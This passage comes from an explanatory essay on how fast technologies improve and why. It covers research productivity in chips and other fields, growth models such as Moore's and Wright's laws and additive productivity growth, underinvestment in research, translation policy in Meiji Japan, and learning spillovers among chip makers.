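Newer research on American companies has challenged the paper's title more than its chip calculation. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms' patents over 46 years and found that the number of patents per researcher had risen. A newer abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (April 2026), reports the same pattern and a fairly steady link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in output per worker. The researchers' explanation for weak growth in the economy as a whole is the one in their title.

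*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from American manufacturing data for 1976 to 2018. Research added more to firms' output than before, but their innovations also became obsolete sooner. For example, if one company's new processor makes a rival's year-old processor worthless, both companies may have done productive research, but the industry gains less than their separate results suggest.

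Neither study shows that doubling the transistor count stayed equally easy. A patent is not a fixed amount of technical progress, and if chip researchers also produced more patents each, every doubling must have required more patents than the last. In *研究開発の収益の上昇* ("Rising returns to R&D"), the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) quotes a study of rising research returns. According to the quoted passage, research does become less productive in some narrow areas, such as transistor growth near physical limits.

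The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to speed up growth by adding researchers, whether human or AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if each researcher now achieves less, a country can compensate by having more of them. Extra researchers will help less if the difficulty is in turning ideas into growth.

### Chips compared with other fields

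Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost every case they studied. In the table, "technology" means yield per acre for crops and, for the American economy, the output firms get from a given amount of labour and equipment. The crop figures include research on pests and weeds as well as on better seeds.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Change for each doubling of the technology | *n*, if *m* is 1 |
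|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | −13% | 0.8 |
| American economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −91% | −2.4 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −3.3% | −92% | −2.7 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −4.4% | −93% | −2.8 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2% | −96% | −3.5 |

Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in any of the other fields, but chips also improved far faster. For each doubling of the technology, chip research lost only about an eighth of its productivity, while research in the other fields lost more than nine-tenths. Bloom and colleagues conclude that chip research had the mildest diminishing returns they measured. Its productivity fell so quickly each year because companies kept expanding the research effort to meet demand for computing.

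The size of the contrast depends partly on how progress is measured. Transistor counts can rise a millionfold, but the sunlight and water that a field receives limit its yield. The crop results also depend on what counts as research. For cotton, which the table leaves out, research productivity rose if pest and weed research is included and fell if it isn't.

For corn, even the trend in effort is uncertain. An OECD essay describes American agricultural research as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year. That would be additive progress, with an *n* of about zero. Bloom and colleagues counted only research on corn, which by their estimate rose at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009, so their *n* is much lower. Either way, the annual percentage gain in yield shrank, from about 1.5% in 1980 to about 1% in 2008.

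## Whether improvement rates rise across many technologies

Historians study printing, steel and chips because these technologies succeeded, so the three may be a poor guide to technology in general. Several research groups have instead collected performance or price records for dozens of technologies to find out whether improvement usually speeds up, slows down or continues at a constant percentage rate.

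### A century of information technology

The best evidence for acceleration comes from information technology. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied six series on how much data people could store, how fast they could send it and how fast they could calculate. Five go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculation series from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

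Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who had assembled the data, assumed that each series improved at a constant percentage rate. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve, whose doubling time could shrink, stay the same or grow. They also allowed for runs of good and bad years. The doubling time shrank in all six series, by more than chance could easily explain.

The data couldn't show what kind of acceleration this was. The main curve reaches infinity at a particular date, which no real technology can do, and the estimates of that date were too uncertain to be useful. A curve with two constant rates separated by one sudden break scored slightly better in five of the six series, but not by enough to choose between the two curves. If a feedback loop were growing stronger, the doubling time should shrink gradually. A single break might only mean that engineers had switched from gears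 to electronics. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer speed, had found a major break around the Second World War.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects acceleration to come from such switches. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains his view that each technology eventually levels off, while the succession of technologies keeps speeding up because each builds on those before it. It also notes that his curve begins with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

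The choice of technologies may also have helped to produce the result. By the early 2000s, it was widely known that computing was improving extremely fast. If someone chooses a technology because it is improving fast today and traces it back to slower times, the record will tend to show acceleration.

Whether improvement appears to accelerate can also depend on the measure. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports an 800-year accelerating trend in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, using a custom measure that combines several features of each weapon. The energy of the arrow or bullet, a more obvious measure, followed no such trend. People also don't use muskets to make better muskets, so an accelerating trend is not enough to show that a technology improved itself.

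### Constant rates in larger samples

Studies of more technologies have mostly assumed a constant percentage rate and tested how well it predicts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this with historical data on 53 technologies. It models each technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*, meaning that the cost falls by a constant percentage on average, but each year also brings a random shock with a permanent effect. The researchers chose various past dates, forecast later costs using only data from before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

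These forecasts can miss by a lot even when the underlying rate never changes. Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year on average, with yearly shocks of about 10%, and a forecaster has five years of data. He expects the cost to fall from 100 to about 37 after ten years. But future shocks will add up, and the five years he saw may have been unusually good or bad. Allowing for both, he should expect the cost to end up between about 21 and 64 roughly two-thirds of the time. A few years of fast improvement are therefore weak evidence that the rate is rising.

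Farmer and Lafond found that the model predicted the size of its own errors well. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology's progress was and how far ahead they were forecasting, the errors for many technologies followed the same distribution. If most of these technologies had been accelerating strongly, the forecasts would have been consistently too pessimistic. Slight acceleration could still have gone undetected among errors this large.

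In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee sorted 97% of American patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated a yearly improvement rate for each. The estimates range from 1.9%, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for a type of network software. Most of the fastest-improving technologies were software.

They inferred each technology's rate of improvement from how central its patents were in the network of patent citations, rather than measuring every technology's performance. They relied on earlier work that had linked central patents to faster progress. They also assumed that each rate was constant, so the results compare technologies with one another and don't show whether any of them sped up. They defend this assumption by arguing that apparent slowdowns are often temporary. Optical lithography, for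 example, seemed to level off but later improved again.

### Does time or experience lower costs?

Under a general version of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *Wright's law*, also called the learning curve, ties cost to cumulative output instead of time. A government can speed up progress by buying more of a product if production experience lowers costs, but not if costs fall with time regardless of purchases.

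In 2013 Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these and other rules using price and production data for 62 technologies, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes as mostly from energy, chemicals and information technology. They too tested forecasts made from earlier data against later prices. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was "not far behind", according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Erin Baker, an engineering professor not involved in the study, said in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* that it was surprising the two laws fitted past data equally well.

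There is a mathematical reason for the close result. Wright's law makes cost proportional to X⁻ᵇ, where *X* is cumulative output and *b* sets the strength of learning. If *X* grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then:

cost ∝ X⁻ᵇ ∝ e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ

This is Moore's law with a rate of *b* × *g*. For example, if costs fall by 20% with each doubling and cumulative output doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year. A third rule, Goddard's law, uses annual output instead of cumulative output. It gives the same curve, because annual output is a fixed fraction of cumulative output when output grows at a constant rate.

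The laws diverge only when output stops growing exponentially. Suppose that annual output in this example levels off. Cumulative output will then take about 13 years to double twice, and over that time Wright's law predicts that a cost of 100 will fall to 64, while Moore's law predicts a fall to 38. Few records contain such a clear change. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that when one law was badly wrong, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

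Even if Wright's law clearly fit the data better than other models, that wouldn't prove that experience caused costs to fall. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs can also increase output.

### Constant amounts in the whole economy

Economists usually measure an economy's technology by its *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output it gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Most growth models assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a constant amount instead.

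His simplest test imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have American TFP data going back to 1947. One extends a straight line and the other assumes a constant percentage growth rate. Both methods fit the first 36 years well, but the straight line does much better from 1984 to 2019. TFP, set to 1 in 1947, rose by about 0.0245 a year, reaching about 1.9 in 1983 and 2.8 in 2019. If it had repeated the percentage growth of the first period, it would have reached about 3.5 in 2019.

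On this view, American productivity growth has slowed in percentage terms because progress adds similar amounts to a growing total. Living standards can still rise by a larger amount each year, because better technology also encourages firms to invest in more equipment.

Philippon then made repeated ten-year and twenty-year forecasts from data going back to 1890. The percentage model's errors were 25 to 40% larger than the additive model's. But the yearly gain increased around 1930, which he links to the large-scale use of electricity, and British income data suggest earlier increases in the late 1600s and around 1830. His model therefore keeps the yearly gain constant within each era and makes it larger in the next.

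*Report likelihood ratios*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that Philippon never calculated how much more probable the data were under his model than under the usual one. Another possible objection is that the two models make different assumptions about random fluctuations. The straight-line model might then fit the data better because it describes the fluctuations better, even if the trend is not straight.

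Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, answered both points. They first gave the percentage model a 90% chance of being right, then updated that probability each year based on how well each model had predicted TFP ten years ahead. The data were inconclusive until about 1960, partly because the increase in the 1930s made the record look curved. By the end, almost all the probability had moved to the additive model. When they ignored the fluctuations and compared only the central forecasts, the additive model's average squared error was less than half the percentage model's.

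The additive model also did better in nearly all of the 23 countries they tested. In Taiwan and South Korea, TFP rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic "miracles", while China's record was ambiguous. But they accept that they can't rule out TFP curving upwards more gently than it would at a constant percentage growth rate. A later version's abstract limits the main claim to the United States and calls growth there "conditionally additive".

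*Is growth linear, not exponential?*, another reply to the 2022 paper, objects that no existing model explains both the recent record and the much longer history before it. One commenter there thought the data since 1955 were too short and noisy to show whether growth is linear or exponential. Jones and colleagues estimate that if TFP grows by 2% a year and is measured with an error of 1%, about ten years of data are enough to tell a straight line from an exponential curve. In practice, more data are needed because real economies also have recessions and changes of trend.

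If Philippon is right about the recent past, feedback in the American economy is weak. Jones and colleagues' suggestion that the power *n* is close to zero ignores the growth in research. The number of American researchers rose more than fivefold over roughly the decades in which TFP doubled. If twice the research produces twice the improvement, *n* would have to be about −2.3 for the yearly gain to stay constant, which is almost the same as the estimate from Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy.

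TFP is an imperfect measure of technology, because economists calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for labour and equipment. It can also rise slowly while some technologies improve very fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that the productivity of American machines on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They argue that slowly improving tasks hold back the whole economy, as testing held back the workshop. Progress in chips can therefore compound while progress in the economy is additive.

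### People and ideas

The widest feedback loop involves population. More people have more ideas, and better farming and medicine let more people survive. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop from one million BC to 1990.

Suppose everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, everyone can use every idea, and each idea raises the number of people the land can feed by a fixed percentage. Then twice as many people will have twice as many ideas a year, and the population will grow at twice the percentage rate. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. In the growth equation, this means research effort grows in proportion to technology, which adds *m* to *n*. If both equal 1, their sum is 2, far above the threshold for acceleration.

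The table uses world population estimates from DeLong (1998), with the growth rates worked out from them.

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.5% |
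| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.8% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.7% |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

Population growth tended to be faster when there were more people, though the first millennium AD is a large exception. Growth could also have sped up for reasons other than new ideas, so Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. These were Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. The regions that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth, as his model predicts. This is good evidence for the loop, but it comes from only a few cases, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to farm.

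The population loop broke in the twentieth century because people had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. The growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved, although there are now over twice as many people to have ideas.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) looked at gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It kept growing quickly as population growth slowed, because incomes rose. He modelled how its growth rate depends on its level, with random shocks, using estimates that go back to at least 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, world product almost inevitably becomes infinite, and the 2026 version of his paper puts the median date for this at 2047.

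Roodman doesn't take this as a literal forecast. Infinite output is physically impossible, and income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily over the past two centuries, which doesn't fit the pattern well. When he added limited natural resources to a model of this type, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than economists usually assume. He had set out to test a more conventional forecast, that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poor countries catch up.

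The figures for early history are also partly guesswork. Hanson (2000) used a world product series built by DeLong, who found a link between income and population growth in the century after 1850 and assumed it held in earlier periods. A neat relation between size and growth in such a series may simply reflect that assumption. Roodman reports that most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions, though only a fifth should if the model has the right amount of randomness. One possible reason is that the estimates are smoother than real history was.

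Hanson instead read the long record as a sequence of eras, each with constant percentage growth. On his reading, the growth rate jumps when people take up farming or industry, and averaging over many eras makes these jumps look like smooth acceleration. Nagy and colleagues couldn't distinguish a smooth curve from a break even in well-documented computing data, so there is little hope of doing so with estimates of the ancient economy.

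### Do technologies with feedback improve faster?

Software and chips have unusually direct feedback loops, and both are among the fastest-improving technologies. Programmers use software to write software, and can copy an improved program at almost no cost. The fast improvement in both fits the idea that feedback speeds up progress, but both industries also attracted enormous amounts of research, and chip makers could improve their products for decades by shrinking the same parts.

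Some comparisons point the other way. Machine tools make parts for other machine tools, yet output per hour grew more slowly among their makers than in the rest of American manufacturing. Solar panels do little to help anyone design better solar panels, but MIT News counts them among the fast improvers. Their fast improvement also counts against a popular explanation, quoted in MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, that batteries failed to improve exponentially because they are chemical devices and not digital ones, since solar panels aren't digital either.

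None of these studies sorted technologies by the strength of their feedback, so they can't directly answer the question. A proper test would rate each technology's feedback before looking at its progress, then compare technologies with similar growth in research effort. It would also have to include technologies that stalled. These tend to be missing from the data because few people keep decades of price records for a product that hardly anyone buys.

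This selection can create a large difference in observed improvement rates even when the underlying rates are the same. Suppose that a thousand technologies all improve by 5% a year on average, with random yearly shocks of 10%. After twenty years, luck alone will have given the best ten an average of about 11% a year. A historian would find many ways in which each of those ten had helped to improve itself, but might also find many in the other 990.

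## How far shared knowledge is underfunded, and what that cost

The chip industry sustained Moore's law by doubling its research effort about every ten years. Each company set its spending by the profits it expected, although some of the benefits went to customers, rivals and later engineers. If firms spend too little for this reason, technologies could have improved faster than they did. How much faster depends on the size of the shortfall and on whether extra research would have permanently raised the rate of improvement or only produced the same improvements sooner.

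### Why firms spend too little

In 1959 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, asked whether the United States was spending enough on basic research, which scientists do without a particular product in mind. A firm pays for research if it expects to earn the money back, but the results of basic research are unpredictable and often most useful in some other industry. A dye maker studying a family of chemicals might discover something that helps people make drugs or film, and earn nothing from it. Nelson expected firms with many kinds of product to do more basic research, because they are more likely to have a use for what they find.

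He also reasoned that a profit-seeking firm increases its research spending until the last dollar spent earns the firm only a dollar. If others benefit too, that last dollar is worth more than a dollar to society, so the country would gain from more research than firms choose to do.

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the argument to invention in general and gave three reasons for underinvestment. The first is risk. Research often fails, and a firm can't insure against failure, because researchers whose failures were insured would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many projects, but this only partly solves the problem.

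Information is also hard to sell. A buyer can't judge a discovery's value until he knows what it is, and by then he has it without paying. Using a discovery in a product usually reveals part of it, and employees take the rest with them when they change jobs.

The third reason is that one more person can use a discovery at almost no extra cost. The best price for existing knowledge is therefore close to zero, but inventors earn nothing at that price. Patents let them charge for their inventions, which encourages them to invent but leads other people to use the inventions less.

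Suppose competing workshops make ploughs at a cost of 100 each and together sell 50 a year at that price. Each cut of 1 in the price would sell one more plough a year. An inventor then finds a way to make a plough for 20. If every workshop could use the method for free, the price would fall to 20, sales would rise to 130, and buyers would gain 7,200 a year.

With a perfect patent, the inventor would earn most by charging the workshops 65 per plough. The price would be 85, and sales would be 65, half as many as with free use. He would collect 4,225 a year and buyers would gain about 860, so more than 2,000 of the possible benefit would be lost. If the research cost the equivalent of 5,000 a year, he wouldn't do it, even though he and the buyers together would gain more than that.

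Secrecy also restricts use, because only the inventor's own workshop can make the cheaper plough. Cornish engineers avoided this trade-off for a time by sharing their improvements, a practice called collective invention, since they were paid for building engines rather than selling designs.

Patents work worst for discoveries that help with further research. Arrow gives the example of someone who finds, after long tests, that a metal resists high heat. A patent might cover uses of that metal, but another inventor may then test chemically similar metals and find a better one. In principle, the second inventor owes something to the first, and so does everyone who benefits from the second inventor's result. No patent office could keep track of such debts, so Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research and thought governments or other non-profit bodies would have to pay for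 much of it.

*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, Nelson's original paper, assumed that firms could rarely patent such results. Universities and companies had patented some of them by the time he wrote *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, where he corrected the assumption. He considered these patents a problem because basic research is most valuable when anyone can build on it.

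### When makers and users wait for each other

*General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, describes a further difficulty with technologies that are used in many industries, such as steam engines and chips. A better version is worth little until those industries redesign their own products to use it.

Suppose a chip maker can spend 10 to develop a faster chip, and a camera maker can spend 10 to develop a camera that needs it. If both invest, each earns 15, a profit of 5. If only one invests, it earns 2, a loss of 8. Each will invest if it expects the other to, but if each waits to see what the other does, neither will invest.

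Having many users adds to the problem. When a camera maker orders better chips, the chip maker has more reason to improve them, which also benefits phone makers, but the camera maker has no reason to count that benefit when it decides how much to spend. Nineteenth-century toolmakers partly solved this by selling the same machine to gunmakers and bicycle makers, but they could recover only what each customer was willing to pay.

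A large customer that commits early can end the waiting. The National Academies report that the young American chip industry received generous government contracts, especially for the Minuteman missile and Apollo programmes. Both programmes needed small, reliable electronics before most companies had any use for them.

### When firms spend too much

Competition can also make firms do too much research. Suppose a company spends 9 to make its product slightly better than a rival's, and wins customers who bring it 10 in profit. If the rival loses 10 and buyers gain only 2, the company gains 1 but society loses 7. Economists call this *business stealing*. Several firms may also race to make the same discovery, and most of what the losers spend is wasted.

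Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on American companies from the 1980s and 1990s. They measured how close firms were in technology by comparing the kinds of patent they held, and how close they were in the market by comparing what they sold. This let them distinguish between firms that could learn from each other and firms that competed for the same customers. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but mostly sold different things.

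Research by technologically similar firms raised a company's productivity, while research by its competitors lowered its market value. The gains were much larger than the losses. In the main estimate, research earned 21% a year for the firm that paid for it and 55% for society. The team also used changes in research tax credits, which altered firms' spending for reasons unrelated to how promising their projects were. In an update, Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) estimated the social return at about four times the private one and found no lasting decline since the 1980s.

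This is strong evidence that American companies do too little research on average. They may still do too much of some kinds, such as developing a drug that differs from a rival's only enough to avoid its patent.

### How large is the shortfall?

Earlier economists had compared costs and benefits for individual inventions. Zvi Griliches (1958) estimated that each dollar of research on hybrid corn brought $7 in benefits. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) reports a median social return of 71% a year across 37 industrial innovations from two later studies. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.) According to the Clinton White House, dozens of studies up to 1990 put the average return to government agricultural research at 35 to 50%. But few people write case studies of failed inventions, so these figures are probably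 too high for research in general.

Studies that compare many firms or industries include failures, but they may miss benefits that arrive decades later or in distant industries. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) reported that these studies estimated social returns of 30% to over 100%, and showed that in a growth model such estimates are a lower bound on the true return. In the version published in 1998, they concluded that the best level of research was at least two to four times the actual level.

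Such a figure rests on the idea that society should add research until its return falls to what other investments earn. If each 1% increase in research adds the same percentage to output, doubling research halves its return. A return of 30% would fall to 15% if research doubled, and to 7.5%, close to the long-run return on shares, if it quadrupled. The shortfall is therefore only as certain as the estimated return and the assumption about how quickly it falls.

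Jones and Summers avoided the problem of tracing individual benefits by looking at the whole economy. They imagined that Americans stopped all research for one year and then carried on with the same projects. The country would save a year of research spending, about 2.7% of its output, but would reach every later level of income a year late. Since income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, it would be about 1.8% poorer from then on. With future income discounted at 5% a year, the benefit of each dollar of research is:

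(0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = $13.30

This calculation includes failed projects, duplicated work and business stealing, because all of them affect either total spending or total income. It also treats all growth in income per person as a result of research. Jones and Summers estimate that each dollar brings $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to arrive. If they count the cost of the new equipment needed to use the discoveries, each dollar of research and equipment spending combined brings $4 to $5.30. If half of growth would have happened without any of this spending, the figures halve. Other corrections raise the estimate, because official statistics miss many improvements in products and most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers consider $5 conservative.

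These are averages over all research, and an extra dollar might achieve less than the average one. Jones and Summers therefore used the growth equation to estimate the value of extra research. Even when they assumed doubling research would produce only 17% more results, an extra dollar returned $3.70, though this figure leaves out the delays and equipment costs.

Estimated returns to government research are also high. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) compared areas of medicine that happened to receive more or less money from the US National Institutes of Health, and found that an extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents by private companies. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), used changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War to estimate that government research outside defence returned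 well over 100% a year through higher business productivity. A return that high suggests that budgets were far too small, though it would be very unlikely to stay that high if spending increased greatly.

The balance between public and private research funding matters because companies spend most of theirs on developing products. According to the National Academies, the federal share of American research spending fell from 48% in 1980 to 28% in 1999, mostly because company spending grew faster.

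### Lost time or lost growth?

In the growth equation, the long-run rate of improvement depends on how fast research effort grows, if the power *n* is below 1. Quadrupling effort once raises its level but not its later growth, so a fourfold shortfall doesn't mean that technology could have improved four times as fast for ever.

Chips show what this means in practice. Their research effort grew by about 7% a year and their transistor count doubled every two years, which implies an *n* of about 0.8 if *m* is 1. Suppose that governments had paid for enough extra research to quadruple the effort in 1971, and had kept it at four times its actual level from then on. At 7% a year, the real industry needed about 20 years to quadruple its effort. The better-funded industry would therefore always have had as many researchers as the real one had 20 years later, and its technology would eventually have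 been about 20 years ahead as well:

lead in years = ln 4 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 20

Twenty years is ten doublings, so chips would eventually have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as real chips made at the same time. But the transistor count would again have doubled every two years, as it did in reality. The table shows how the lead builds up. In the last two columns, researchers often duplicate each other's work, so *m* is 0.5 and quadrupling the effort only doubles the yearly improvement. Raising *n* to 0.9 in those columns keeps the return to research at 5.

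| Years after effort quadruples | Lead, no duplication | Doubling time, no duplication | Lead, with duplication | Doubling time, with duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 years | 6 months | 0 years | 12 months |
| 5 | 9 years | 11 months | 4 years | 14 months |
| 10 | 13 years | 15 months | 7 years | 15 months |
| 20 | 17 years | 20 months | 12 years | 18 months |
| 50 | 19 years | 23 months | 17 years | 22 months |
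| Eventually | 20 years | 24 months | 20 years | 24 months |

With duplication, engineers in 1981 would have had the chips of 1988 rather than those of 1994. The eventual lead is the same, but duplication makes much of it arrive decades later.

The slower columns are more realistic. No number of engineers could have made chips double every six months, because a wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory. In 1971 the industry also couldn't have found four times as many good semiconductor engineers without training them first. The fourfold figure is an estimate for the whole economy, and nobody has shown that it applies to chips.

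The extra money would also have to continue. If effort fell back to its normal path after ten years, the 13-year lead would shrink to about eight years over the following decade, because the easier improvements would be gone and the real industry's growing staff would be catching up. If transistors can't shrink beyond some size, the better-funded industry would reach that limit sooner, but its lead would end once the real industry reached it too.

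For technologies with weaker feedback, the gain in performance is much smaller. The record of the American economy implies an *n* of about −2.3 if *m* is 1. Quadrupling research would then eventually make the economy's technology about 50% more productive than it would otherwise be. That would be a very large gain in living standards, though far smaller than the thousandfold gain in chips.

The conclusion changes if *n* is 1. Suppose a constant research staff improves a technology by 10% a year. A staff four times as large would improve it by 40% a year for as long as they kept working if *m* is 1, or by 20% if *m* is 0.5. Underfunding would permanently reduce growth, and the gap between what the smaller and larger staffs achieved would widen every year.

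If *n* is above 1, extra research makes acceleration come sooner. In the earlier example with an *n* of 1.2, if *m* is 1, quadrupling the research effort would move the point where the formula reaches infinity from year 50 to the middle of year 13. Something would interrupt this growth long before then, but a modest shortfall in early research could still delay an enormous change.

The chip, crop and economy-wide records all point to an *n* below 1. On that evidence, underfunding mostly delayed progress. The delay can still do permanent harm, since a patient who died of an infection in 1930 could not benefit from a drug that went on sale in 1945.

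### Japan's translators

Governments have sometimes paid to spread existing knowledge rather than to discover more. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) studies one of the largest such attempts, in Meiji Japan (1868–1912).

A search of library catalogues in 33 languages found that in 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese readers were little better off, and translation was difficult because Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery. When the lord Shimazu Nariakira wanted to understand an English book on cotton spinning, he had to send it to Nagasaki, where it took a year to translate into Dutch, which his adviser could read.

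Private publishers had little reason to solve this problem. Anyone could paraphrase a finished translation and sell it, and a new technical word was useful only if other translators adopted it. After American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. A much larger one followed in 1871. Translators built new words from familiar Chinese characters. For example, "telegraph" became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

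The state also paid for most of the translating. Juhász and colleagues found that at least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese published by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books.

Japan's exports shifted towards manufactured goods soon afterwards. These made up about a quarter of exports until 1883, then rose to around 60% by 1896. To test whether the translated books had helped, the economists measured how useful British inventions were to each industry by comparing the wording of its technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile yarn scored highest and lead lowest. If translated knowledge mattered, high-scoring industries should have grown faster in Japan once the books were available.

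Industries that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. High-scoring industries had grown more slowly than others between 1875 and 1880, before most of the translations, but by 1895 the pattern had reversed. Countries whose people spoke one of the four main technical languages also did relatively well in these industries, while poorer countries without such books generally did not.

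The timing makes some other explanations less likely, since Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and carried out many of its main reforms by 1875. But besides providing books, the government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, many of them British, who could show people how to use the machines the books described. The share of boys in elementary school also rose from 58% in 1879 to 91% in 1890, when the number of books was growing fastest. The study can't fully separate these causes, and its measure explains only about a ninth of the differences in export growth between Japanese industries.

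Juhász and colleagues consider access to technical books necessary but not sufficient. China had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, but after the disaster of the Great Leap Forward, its people were hardly richer in 1961 than in 1950.

Japan's translators mostly spread methods that British firms had used for decades. Like Moxon's printing manual, their books could bring a poor workshop closer to the standard of a good one, but Japan had many more workshops, and they had much more to learn. In 1870 the country had no modern cotton mills. By 1910, according to figures that Juhász and colleagues cite, its spinning and weaving mills produced almost as much per unit of equipment as Britain's.

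## Shared research among chip makers

British cotton-spinning methods took decades to reach Japan, but chip makers can learn from a foreign rival while both are still making the same chip. Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured this learning in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, using quarterly sales of memory chips by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The chips came in seven generations, each storing four times as much data as the one before.

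Practice makes memory chips cheaper mainly because fewer turn out faulty. At first as many as 90% may not work, but an experienced factory can bring that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow had no figures for firms' costs, so they inferred them from market prices and each firm's share of sales. They estimated that costs fell by about 20% on average for each doubling of experience, and that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one.

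A firm with many rivals can learn more from their combined output than from its own, even if it learns only a third as much from each rival chip as from one it makes itself. Suppose ten firms have each made a million chips. Each firm has the experience of its own million, plus the equivalent of three million more from the nine million its rivals made, so three-quarters of its experience comes from rivals. In the real industry, firms also usually learned more in total from everyone else's output than from their own.

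When one of the ten firms makes an extra chip, it gains one chip's worth of experience and its nine rivals together gain three chips' worth. The firm has no reason to consider its rivals' gain, so it may produce less than would be best for the industry and its customers. But Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge spread between firms. If firms paid for some of it through joint ventures or by hiring each other's engineers, that part was not a free benefit.

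Knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them, so a government that subsidises its own chip makers is also paying for some of their foreign rivals' learning. Much less knowledge carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found even weak evidence of it in only two of the seven generations. Experience with each kind of chip made it cheaper to produce but helped firms little with the next, so this sort of learning explains little of Moore's law.

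Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that chip factories improved because engineers looked for the causes of faults and removed them, not automatically as they made more chips. When a factory introduced a new process, improvement on its older ones slowed, because the same engineers had to work on both. Factories also started better with a new process if they were close to the site where engineers had developed it and used the same equipment as that site.

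Preliminary estimates in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) suggest that chip makers learn less from production than people commonly believe, but that much of what they learn still crosses borders. The researchers think this happens largely because companies choose to license technology, work with foreign partners and take their designs to foreign factories. These spillovers may not continue, because companies could choose to stop or governments could make them.

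### SEMATECH

If learning takes deliberate work, rival firms can do some of that work together. American chip makers tried this in the late 1980s, when Japanese firms were overtaking them. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore recalls that Japanese factories produced two to three times as many wafers as American ones in the same time with the same equipment.

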